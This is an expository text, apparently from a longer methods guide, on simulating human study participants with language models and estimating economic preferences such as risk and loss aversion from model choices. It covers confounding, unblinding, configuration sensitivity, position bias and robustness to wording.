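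*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Here the treatment changed the simulated person as well as the market. In one experiment, simulated users described only by age and sex discussed a film with an AI assistant, which had instructions to be positive about the film in one condition and negative in the other. Lin and colleagues then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. They call such questions *negative controls*, because the treatment should not affect the answers. A chat about a film cannot change a real person's race, so any systematic difference between the conditions shows that the model is simulating different people in each.

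Lin and colleagues measured these differences by total variation distance and found substantial ones across models. In another experiment, simulated users read a leading statement and then answered survey questions. The differences were largest in Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In the film experiment, however, Gemma 3 4B and one other model, the two smallest and oldest, showed very little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model which is better at inferring a coherent person from little context will also infer more from the treatment. If they are right, this source of error could grow as models improve, although the survey result does not fit that pattern.

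The distance needs a baseline because it is above zero even when nothing has changed. The researchers used 30 answers per condition for most models. With that many answers and two equally likely options, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10. Chance does not explain why the distances differed so much between models, or why many shrank when the researchers added details to the profiles.

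### Stating the missing circumstances

One remedy is to add the missing circumstances to the prompt. Gui and Toubia generated 500 customer profiles for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and ran each profile at every price. The average demand curve improved but still did not match the human one.

Next they fixed the price of a competing product. For Coca-Cola, they set it at $8.26, the same as Coca-Cola's regular price. The model could no longer infer from a low Coca-Cola price that the rival was cheap too, but demand now fell all at once. Simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused if it cost more. Real customers differ in how much they notice and care about other brands, so their demand falls gradually. By mentioning the rival's price, the researchers had made it the deciding factor. Psychologists call this *focalism*,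 the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a description draws attention to.

In a human study, a researcher can measure a competing product's price and adjust for it in the analysis after people have made their choices, but in a simulation she has to put that price in the prompt, where it affects the model's choice.

Gui and Toubia also added personal details in 12 stages. With 14 details, mostly demographic, the mean absolute error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, the lowest of any stage. The error then rose as they added measures of risk aversion, financial literacy, environmentalism and other traits. It was 0.203 with 25 details and 0.193 with 30. A researcher without human results for comparison could not have known where to stop.

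Lin and colleagues had more success with details chosen for the particular experiment. After the treatment, they asked each simulated user about an attribute that the profile had left open. They drew one answer at random from the two conditions combined, added it to the profile in both conditions, and reran the experiment. In the survey experiments, adding region, income, education and marital status initially made the simulated populations less alike in several models. Adding religion and, later, answers to questions tailored to the topic made them more alike. The estimated treatment effects shifted during the first few rounds and then settled. In the conversations about books and films, the method worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

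Lin and colleagues tested whether the two conditions contained similar people but did not compare the resulting effects with those from a human experiment, so their result does not refute the point about focalism. The Coca-Cola simulation with a fixed rival price would have passed a check on that price, which was the same in every condition, but its demand curve was still unrealistic.

### Telling the model about the experiment

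The other remedy is to remove the ambiguity by describing the experiment to the model. Researchers usually keep human participants *blind*, not telling them what varies between conditions or what the researchers expect to find, because participants might otherwise try to give the expected answer. Simulations have mostly copied this practice, but Gui and Toubia recommend dropping it, which they call *unblinding*.

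A researcher can do this in several ways. She can keep the simulated customer and one price per prompt, but add that the price was drawn at random and list the other possible prices. She can present all the prices in one prompt, although the model may then make its answers artificially consistent. Or she can leave out the customers and ask the model to predict the results of the whole experiment. Gui and Toubia tested the last version, which is the simplest.

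It outperformed the other remedies the researchers tried. The predictions still differed from what people did and depended on the range of prices in the described experiment. When the researchers replaced one experiment covering zero to twice the regular price with two experiments that each covered half that range, the combined curve changed. Newer models were more consistent, but not perfectly so.

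One may object that this model is forecasting an experiment rather than taking part in one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that unblinding may make the causal comparison cleaner, but warns that an explicit experimental framing can alter the psychological process the researcher set out to simulate.

How much this matters depends on the researcher's purpose. If she only wants to predict the average human response, she can judge a forecast by its accuracy, however the model produced it. She should still consider why the forecast was accurate. Economics textbooks explain that demand falls as prices rise, so a model whose prompt reveals that it is predicting a pricing experiment can produce a sensible demand curve with little information about shoppers. Accurate forecasts of grocery demand are therefore limited evidence that the model can predict experiments whose results aren't in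 textbooks.

A forecast of average demand contains no individual answers, so a researcher cannot use it to see whether a participant would misread the instructions. She also cannot use it to measure the model's own preferences, because the model is not choosing anything for itself.

The test also doesn't show why unblinding helped. The blinded prompt told the model to be a customer, whereas the unblinded one asked it to predict the overall results, so the role changed along with the information about the design. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to test both the customer and the forecaster with and without a description of the experiment. If the customer who knows that the price is random produces a realistic curve, unblinding works for simulated participants. If only the forecasters do well, the improvement comes from asking the model for a prediction instead of a simulation.

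### 252 versions of one study

Each of these remedies gives the researcher more decisions to make. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the universities of Bern and Oxford, measured how much these decisions matter. He used data from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve (the "just world" scale) and one on their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

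He simulated these people with nine models, each at two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, depending on the model. The prompts gave either no demographic details, just age and gender, or an extensive profile. He presented the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one. Combining these options gave 252 configurations.

Cummins compared the simulated data with the human data on three outcomes. The first was whether people with high scores also received high simulated scores. The correlations ran from −0.24 to 0.40 for the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings, so even the best configurations ranked people poorly. The second was the distribution of scores. On average, the simulated distributions were clearly further from the human data than two random halves of the human data were from each other.

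The third was the correlation between the two questionnaires, which was 0.26 in the human data. The simulated values ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, none or a negative one. GPT-3.5 with an extensive profile and one question at a time came closest, with 0.24 at temperature 1. The same model and prompt gave 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

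No configuration was best on every outcome. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires.

With only 85 people, the human correlation is uncertain; its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins therefore repeatedly split the human sample in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.26 for the simulations. On average, 45% of the configurations had a smaller error than the human half. At least one did in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher who tries many configurations can easily find one that looks excellent. The configurations that most often predicted better than the human half contained little or no demographic information, although varied profiles are supposed to be central to a silicon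 sample.

Random sampling by the models does not seem to explain the spread, because the configurations at temperature zero covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

In a second study, Cummins applied this approach to a successful published simulation, the third study in a paper by Argyle and colleagues. They had GPT-3 predict each survey respondent's answer to one question from the same person's other answers, then calculated how strongly each pair of questions was related in the human and in the simulated data. The two sets of relationships had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins reran the procedure on 500 respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen produced too few usable answers, partly because models refused to guess someone's race, gender or age. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

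The best configuration was GPT-3.5 with full information, a narrative profile and a temperature of 1.5. The same model, with full demographic information and the same temperature, had ranked near the bottom quarter at recovering the correlation in the first study. So a good result on one task is a poor reason to choose a configuration for another, since the result may reflect peculiarities of the first task. Preference parameters fitted to a model's own choices can be just as unstable.

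### Preregistration and complete records

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the silicon sample is for, which human data they will compare it with and what counts as success, ideally in a public preregistration. He also suggests listing the plausible configurations beforehand and reporting the results for all of them in a *specification curve*, a chart that orders the estimates from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds generally or only under a few settings.

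These steps make it harder to pick a configuration because of its results, but they constrain researchers less than they do in human experiments. A researcher can run hundreds of simulations in an afternoon before registering anything, without leaving the recruitment and payment records that a human experiment leaves.

Preregistering a bad configuration also does not make it accurate. If all the configurations in a specification curve share an error, the curve will not reveal it. For example, if no prompt states the rival's price, every model may infer it from the price of Coca-Cola, and the estimates of the demand curve could agree closely and all be wrong.

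A researcher who has some human data can choose a configuration on one part and test it on the rest. Cummins tried this with both of his studies. In the first, the best configuration estimated a correlation of 0.169 between the questionnaires in the half used to choose it, where the true value was 0.165. In the other half it estimated −0.02, and the true value was 0.357. The small sample probably explains much of this failure, since the true values in the two halves also differed by 0.19. In the larger second study, agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

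Other researchers can make little use of any of this unless they know exactly what the simulated participants saw. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, address this by turning a written study into a program. The program has one command for showing participants information and another for asking them questions, while ordinary code handles random assignment, rounds and payoffs. The participants' configuration is separate, so a researcher can change the model or the profile without changing the study. For every question, the software records the configuration, the condition, the text visible to the participant, the raw output and the answer it extracted.

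Twelve social scientists tried the tool on studies they knew well. It flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details for them to settle, between 4 and 15 per study. In one case, the rating scale in a paper's methods section did not match the one used in the experiment. Without such a check, two teams could simulate the same study with different scales and attribute the difference in their results to their models.

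The records make a simulation easier to inspect and repeat, but they do not validate its results. Liu and colleagues recommend the programs for examining procedures, developing studies and investigating AI behaviour, and say that claims about people still need human evidence. The records can also miss confounding. The log of a pricing study would contain the 8-dollar price from the prompt, but not the price the model had assumed for a rival brand. To find the assumed price, the researcher has to ask a simulated participant what the rival brand costs in each condition. The software lets her do this without adding the question to the participant's memory, so it does not influence later answers.

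## How economic parameters are fitted to a model's choices

To measure a model's own preferences, a researcher records its choices without a persona and fits a *preference parameter* to them, a number that measures a trait such as risk aversion or loss aversion. She cannot check the result against human data. The parameter could matter to someone who asks an AI assistant to invest money without saying how much risk to take, because the assistant's default then determines the risk. But a statistical program will usually return a number for any set of choices, so she also has to test whether the choices are consistent enough for the number to describe a preference.

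### Preferences from noisy choices

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, *revealed preference*, in 1938. Suppose an investor can choose between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely the return varies, so B pays more on average but is riskier. If she chooses B, she reveals that the extra return is worth the extra risk to her. More choices narrow down how much risk she will accept, provided they are consistent. If she chose A over B, B over a third portfolio C, and C over A, no ranking could explain all three choices.

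People, like language models, sometimes choose differently when offered the same two options, A and B, again. A *random utility model* allows for this by giving each option a value made up of a systematic part and random noise. The person chooses the option with the highest total. The closer the systematic values are, the more often the noise changes the choice. Researchers can therefore estimate how strongly someone prefers B to A from how often she chooses it.

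McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to a 1927 proposal by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. McFadden points out that the same formula can describe one person whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next, or a population of people with different but fixed tastes who each choose once. The population reading suits economists because every individual in it is consistent, but it does not suit a language model that answers the same prompt many times, since all the answers come from the same logits. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) therefore fits one set of parameters to a single configuration and rejects the *mixed logit*, a common alternative that lets the parameters differ between individuals.

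### Why sampling a token fits the same formula

The formula that turns logits into token probabilities is the same as in McFadden's *conditional logit*, a standard random utility model in economics. To see why, let token $i$ have logit $z_i$ and give it the total

$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the *Gumbel distribution*, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Token $i$ has the highest total if, for every other token $j$,

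$$\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}.$$

For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that all of these inequalities hold is the product

$$\prod_{j \neq i} \exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon_i}\, e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}\right).$$

To allow for every possible $\varepsilon_i$, multiply this by the Gumbel density, $e^{-\varepsilon_i}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_i})$, and integrate. Write $K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$, where the sum includes $i$ itself, and substitute $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$. Then

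$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

which is the formula for drawing a token. The logits are the systematic part of the value, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

With two options, the *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that developers also use it to train models such as ChatGPT on human feedback.

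*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this equivalence to measure how models trade off risk and return. In studies of people, economists cannot observe the systematic part of a choice, so they have to assume a distribution for the noise in order to estimate it. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the logits directly and set the temperature.

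### What turns a logit into a utility

The derivation holds for any prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with preferences. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a high logit, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris to Lyon. To read logits as utilities, Buchanan and Foster need a further assumption:

$$z_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta.$$

Here $V_i$ is the utility of option $i$, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that converts utility into logits and is the same in every menu. The term $\zeta$ can differ between prompts but is the same for all the options in one prompt, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one option's logit from another's. $V_i$ must depend only on the option. If the model adds something to the logit of whichever portfolio comes first, or if a new wording changes the difference between the same two portfolios' logits, then the logits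 reflect other influences besides utility.

Buchanan and Foster also have to choose a formula for $V$. They suppose that a return of $x$ percent has utility $x - \beta x^2$. The average of $x$ is the expected return $\mu$, and the average of $x^2$ is the variance plus the squared mean, so

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2.$$

A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return counts, and a negative value means risk seeking.

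$R$ is 10² + 5² = 125 for portfolio A and 20² + 12² = 544 for B. Buchanan and Foster estimate that GPT-4o has a $\beta$ of 0.007 and a $\kappa$ of 0.381. A's utility is then 5 − 0.007 × 125, or about 4.13, and B's is 12 − 0.007 × 544, or about 8.19. Multiplying the utility gap of 4.07 by $\kappa$ gives a logit gap of 1.55, so at temperature 1 the model chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.55})$, or about 82%. A chooser with this $\beta$ would need an expected return of about 7.3% to accept B's standard deviation instead of A's, and B offers 12%.

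With many other utility formulas, more risk aversion can make the safe choice less likely. Suppose the utility of $x$ dollars is $1 - e^{-ax}$, where a higher $a$ means more risk aversion, and the choice is between 10 dollars for certain and an equal chance of 5 or 30 dollars. If $\kappa$ is 50, someone with $a = 0.3$ takes the certain 10 dollars 96% of the time. Someone with $a = 1$ takes them only 54% of the time, because both options' utilities are so close to 1 that the difference between them has little effect on the choice. A researcher who observes 54% cannot tell whether the chooser is extremely risk averse or nearly indifferent.

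Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester drew attention to this problem in 2018. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes their alternative, the *random parameter model*, in which random variation in risk aversion is the only source of noise. Under this model, nobody chooses an option that every risk-averse person would reject, so it is a poor fit for language models, which assign every token some probability. Buchanan and Foster instead avoid the problem by using a utility gap that changes at a steady rate as $\beta$ rises. The gap is $\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two portfolios.

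### Estimating risk aversion with and without logits

Buchanan and Foster studied twelve models available in June 2026, seven open-weight and five closed. None was set to reason before answering, and some, such as GPT-4o, were already old. The prompt listed two options "for your annual financial portfolio", included an instruction to answer only A or B, and ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the model's choice.

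For the open-weight models, they read the logits of the two labels and calculated the gap for each menu:

$$z_A - z_B = \kappa\,\Delta\mu - \kappa\beta\,\Delta R.$$

One menu gives one equation with two unknowns, so the researcher needs at least one more menu. Suppose a second menu raises B's standard deviation from 20% to 45%, which increases its $R$ to 2,169. With GPT-4o's estimated parameters, the logit gap is 1.55 in favour of B in the first menu and 2.78 in favour of A in the second. Only one pair of parameter values, 0.381 and 0.007, fits both gaps.

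Real logits do not follow the formula exactly, so Buchanan and Foster fitted a linear regression to the logits from 680 menus, which they selected to make differences in return and risk large and only weakly related. If the regression coefficients are $\theta_1$ for $\Delta\mu$ and $\theta_2$ for $\Delta R$, the estimates are $\kappa = \theta_1$ and $\beta = -\theta_2/\theta_1$. The temperature does not affect these estimates, because it is applied only when logits are converted to probabilities.

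For the closed models, they sampled choices instead. They presented 400 menus in two orders and asked for 20 answers each time, or 16,000 answers per model. They used *maximum likelihood*, which finds the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. If the formula predicts that the model chooses A in menu $j$ with probability $p_j$, and it does so in $Y_j$ of $n_j$ valid answers, the program maximises

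$$\sum_j \left[Y_j \ln p_j + (n_j - Y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right].$$

Doubling both $\kappa$ and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone determine only their ratio. Buchanan and Foster could estimate $\kappa$ because they had set the temperature to 1. They would not have needed to know the temperature to estimate $\beta$.

Sampled choices carry less information than logits. With 20 draws, for example, a gap of 7 logits is hard to distinguish from a gap of 10, because the model picks the favoured option practically every time in both cases. In the emotion experiments of *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B almost never gambled after some prompts that induced fear, so the researchers could not fit a stable curve. When other models in those experiments answered without reasoning first, their choice probabilities often barely changed with the difference in expected value. That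 corresponds to a $\kappa$ near zero, and since the estimate of $\beta$ divides by $\kappa$, even a small error can then change the estimate greatly.

The same approach works for other preferences if the researcher changes the formula for $V$. To estimate what a model would pay for a feature, she divides the feature's coefficient by the price coefficient and reverses the sign. If a view raises the log-odds by 0.6 and each extra dollar lowers them by 0.03 (invented figures), the view is worth 20 dollars. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted models' choices in games similar to the dictator game with a formula that subtracts a penalty for unequal payoffs. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was higher than is typical for people.

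### Removing the advantage of first place

Many models have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list. Suppose GPT-4o adds one logit to whichever portfolio comes first. In the original order, the safer portfolio comes first, so the logit gap in favour of the riskier one falls from 1.55 to 0.55, and the model chooses the riskier portfolio 63% of the time instead of 82%. A researcher who saw only this order and kept $\kappa$ at 0.381 would mistake the position bias for risk aversion. She would solve 0.381 × (7 − 419$\beta$) = 0.55 and get a $\beta$ of about 0.013, nearly twice the true value.

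When the order is reversed, the riskier portfolio comes first and gets the bonus. The gap is then 2.55, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.0007, close to risk neutrality. Averaging the two gaps gives 1.55 again, which implies the correct $\beta$ of 0.007. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented every estimation menu in both orders.

A researcher who works from choice frequencies has to convert them to log-odds before averaging. In this example the model chooses the riskier portfolio 63% of the time in one order and 93% in the other. Averaging these frequencies directly gives 78%, which would imply a $\beta$ of about 0.009.

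Averaging removes the bonus completely if it is equally large in both orders of the same menu, even if it differs between menus. For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster instead estimated a single average bonus for all menus, which is a rougher correction because position bias varies between menus. When Gemma 4 had to choose between two identical portfolios, it gave almost all the probability to one label, but its average position effect across the estimation menus was only 0.57 logits, which would produce a split of about 64 to 36.

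### Twelve risk-averse models

Here are Buchanan and Foster's estimates. The last two columns show how evenly each model treated identical portfolios and how stable its odds were when the menu also included an inferior third portfolio. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | $\kappa$ | $\beta$ | Identical portfolios | Third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
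| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
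| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Every model was risk averse, and $\beta$ varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for the smaller Qwen model to 0.0114 for Ministral. Differences of this size change decisions. In the menu where B has a standard deviation of 45%, a chooser prefers B only if $\beta$ is below about 0.0034, so the smaller Qwen model would favour B and Ministral would favour A.

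A model with a higher $\beta$ can still take the safe option less often. Ministral has a higher $\beta$ than GPT-4o, but the estimates imply that in that same menu it chooses the riskier portfolio 17% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. Ministral's $\kappa$ is about a quarter of GPT-4o's, so its choices are much more random.

The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps, partly because the menus had large differences in return and risk. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random from the same range of portfolios, the formula explained only 48% to 71%. The estimates of $\beta$ changed by no more than about 12%, but $\kappa$ rose for all seven models (from 1.48 to 2.03 for Gemma 4). Logit gaps seem to level off as utility differences grow, which conflicts with the assumption that $\kappa$ is the same in every menu.

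Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, warn that many studies interpret a fitted parameter without checking how well the formula predicts choices. They fitted a wide range of utility functions to the lottery choices of six small open-weight models and tested each fit on new lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of an instruction-tuned Llama model but only 60% for a reasoning model built on Llama, where random guessing would predict 50%. Such low accuracy leaves little reason to trust the parameter, although the model may still have a stable preference, since a model with a small $\kappa$ also chooses unpredictably. The best function also differed between models, which makes their parameters hard to compare.

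Buchanan and Foster used the same formula for every model, but changing the prompt's wording could affect their estimates as much as changing the model. They repeated the test on the open-weight models with a compact, table-like prompt and with a prompt that replaced words such as "choose" with "select". Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both prompts. The smaller Llama's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact prompt, too close to zero to count as clear evidence of risk aversion.

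### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices met six conditions that economists expect of a stable preference. Most models did well on four of them. *Completeness* requires the model to answer A or B and nothing else, so its score is what Aher and colleagues call the validity rate. It was at least 0.90 for every model except the larger Llama, which gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. *Monotonicity* requires the model to give a higher probability to a portfolio that has both a higher return and less risk. All twelve models passed every time, but the test is easy because no risk-averse chooser would want the inferior portfolio. *Transitivity* rules out cycles among three portfolios. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86, and the others scored at least 0.95. *Continuity* requires the model to be indifferent at some point as a portfolio gradually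 improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and every model was.

The models did much worse on *reflexivity*, the equal treatment of identical options. If $g$ is the logit gap between two labels for the same portfolio, the score at temperature 1 is $2/(1+e^{|g|})$. Ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3.

In their main text, Buchanan and Foster call this harmless because either label leads to the same portfolio. Their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. When the order of the options was reversed, the open-weight models sometimes chose the same position again and so switched portfolios. They never did this when one portfolio was clearly better, but they did it in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs that were about equally good. An investor who asks only once may therefore get a portfolio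 that depends on which option she listed first.

The sixth condition is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. McFadden explains why this can be unreasonable for people. If people are split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and are then also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, about half should still choose the pony. But under this condition the odds between the pony and each bicycle must stay even, so the pony's share falls to a third.

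Buchanan and Foster avoided this difficulty by adding a portfolio, C, that was worse than both A and B. Within one prompt, the odds between A and B depend only on their own logits. But mentioning C changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for A and B. GPT-4o's score of 0.30 corresponds to a shift of roughly 1.7 in the log-odds. In the first menu, a shift of that size would change B's share of the choices between A and B from 82% to about 45% or 96%, depending on its direction.

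These scores are hard to compare across models, because a model with a small $\kappa$ has small logit gaps of every kind. The smaller Llama scored best on both tests, partly because it responded weakly to everything, including risk and return, and its $\kappa$ was by far the lowest. Dividing its average position effect by $\kappa$ shows that being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return, compared with 2.2 points for the larger Qwen model, which scored almost zero on identical portfolios.

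### Giving a model a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan (2026) writes in a blog post about the study that researchers should ask whether AI agents have consistent preferences before testing whether people can impose their own. The study does both. To test the second, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller Llama towards two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 (close to risk neutral) and 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the log-odds that a chooser with the target $\beta$ would have and adjusted the model's weights to bring its logit gap closer to that value.

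On new menus, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are 4.3 and 3.5 reported standard errors away from the targets. These differences matter little in practice. In the menu where B has a standard deviation of 45%, the estimates imply that the nearly risk-neutral version chooses B 99.9% of the time and the risk-averse version 16%.

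The training also penalised the model for favouring a label and for changing its odds when an inferior third portfolio appeared. Afterwards, both versions scored about 0.99 on identical portfolios. An earlier round of training without all of these penalties had hit the target values of $\beta$ almost as well, but the scores for the third portfolio were only 0.59 and 0.36, compared with 0.80 and 0.95 with the penalties. Training the model to have a risk attitude did not also make it consistent, so Buchanan and Foster had to train for consistency separately.

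In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to economic games. They calculated the best strategies for explicit utility functions and fine-tuned models on those strategies. Before fine-tuning, the models cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives.

### A default before reasoning

Buchanan and Foster's $\beta$ describes how a model chooses when it has no persona and must answer in a single token. Sampling more answers does not make $\beta$ describe a human population.

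A model may choose differently when it can write more than one token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with the answers they wrote out in full. The two often disagreed, and the first-token probabilities were more sensitive to the format of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster's prompt makes such a mismatch less likely by asking for a letter and supplying the start of the answer, but it leaves the model no room to reason.

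When four of the small open-weight models were asked to explain their thinking before choosing, $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for the smaller Llama and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and the smaller Qwen. Position bias became stronger in all four models, and Qwen's switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles and found that models trained to reason behaved differently from the rest. The order of the options barely affected the reasoning models, and the leading ones almost always chose the higher expected payoff. A chooser who always did so would have a $\beta$ of zero, so the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found in all twelve models may not extend to reasoning models. After comparing related open-weight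 models, Ge and colleagues concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between the two groups.

The researchers also gave the gambles to 360 people. Conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, matched the human choices poorly, and the highest correlation for any leading model was 0.42. The reasoning models made the most consistent choices but generally resembled people even less.

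## Whether a fitted parameter survives a change of wording

When Buchanan and Foster replaced words such as "choose" with "select", Ministral's estimated risk aversion fell by more than half. Anyone who wants to call such an estimate the model's preference therefore needs an argument, and the argument has three premises:

- *Fit*: the formula predicts the model's choices.
- *Invariance*: the model makes the same choices when the researcher describes the same options differently.
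- *Re-estimation*: choices under the new description yield the same parameter.

A new wording usually changes both a model's choices and the parameter fitted to them, or neither, but there are exceptions. The model may choose the riskier option more often in some lotteries and less often in others, so that many choices change while the parameter stays the same. The parameter can also change a lot when the choices barely change, if those choices contain little information about it.

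Repeating one prompt doesn't test whether a model's answers survive a change of wording. Most models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reported similar beliefs about a risk and made similar decisions across 30 runs of an identical task. These models weren't answering at random, but their answers could still depend on the phrasing that all 30 runs shared. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses *stability* for robustness to small changes, such as answer format, option order and phrasing, and *consistency* for robustness to larger ones, such as the size of the payoffs or who receives them. The three premises concern stability, so a model could satisfy them all and still behave differently in another kind of task.

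### Prospect theory and a coin toss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory* in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more. The value of an outcome of $x$ dollars is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

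If $\sigma$ is below 1, each further dollar adds less value than the last. The number $\lambda$ is loss aversion, and above 1 it makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. People also distort probabilities. A probability $p$ enters the calculation as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

which inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones when $\gamma$ is below 1. An option that wins $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $y$ is worth $w(p)\,v(x) + w(1-p)\,v(-y)$.

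The human estimates that researchers often use for comparison are 0.67 for $\sigma$, 2.63 for $\lambda$ and 0.685 for $\gamma$, from a 2010 study by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen. With this value of $\gamma$, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 77%.

One coin toss in their experiment wins or loses 4 dollars. Another wins 30 or loses 21, so it pays 4.50 on average. A 50% chance counts as 0.45, so for the typical participant, whose $\lambda$ is 2.63, the second toss is worth 0.45 × (9.77 − 2.63 × 7.69), or about −4.7. The first is worth about −1.9, so the typical participant prefers it even though it pays nothing on average. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 1 would value the tosses at 0 and about +0.9 and take the second. The preference switches at a $\lambda$ of about 1.4, so a choice between them shows whether a person's $\lambda$ is above or below 1.4.

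### Fits that pass and estimates at the limit

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues (a different team from Wang, Li and Chen) gave seven models the lotteries that Tanaka's team used. The lotteries come in 35 pairs, each with a safer and a riskier option. In 28 pairs every outcome is a gain, and the other seven are coin tosses like those above. Each model answered every pair 256 times without a persona, for a total of 8,960 answers per model. The researchers prompted the five open-weight models not to reason. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason but were told not to calculate expected values.

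To test fit, Wang and colleagues used two criteria. The predicted share of safe choices had to be within 20 percentage points of the actual share on average, and the formula had to improve on coin-flipping by a minimum amount. They measured the improvement by McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{formula}}}{\ln L_{\text{coin flip}}},$$

where $L$ is the probability of the observed answers, and set the threshold at 0.10. Five models passed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both criteria.

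An average error of 20 points is a lenient standard, but the $R^2$ threshold can be strict for a model whose choices are noisy. If a model picked its favoured option 70% of the time in every lottery, a formula that predicted each share exactly would score only 0.12.

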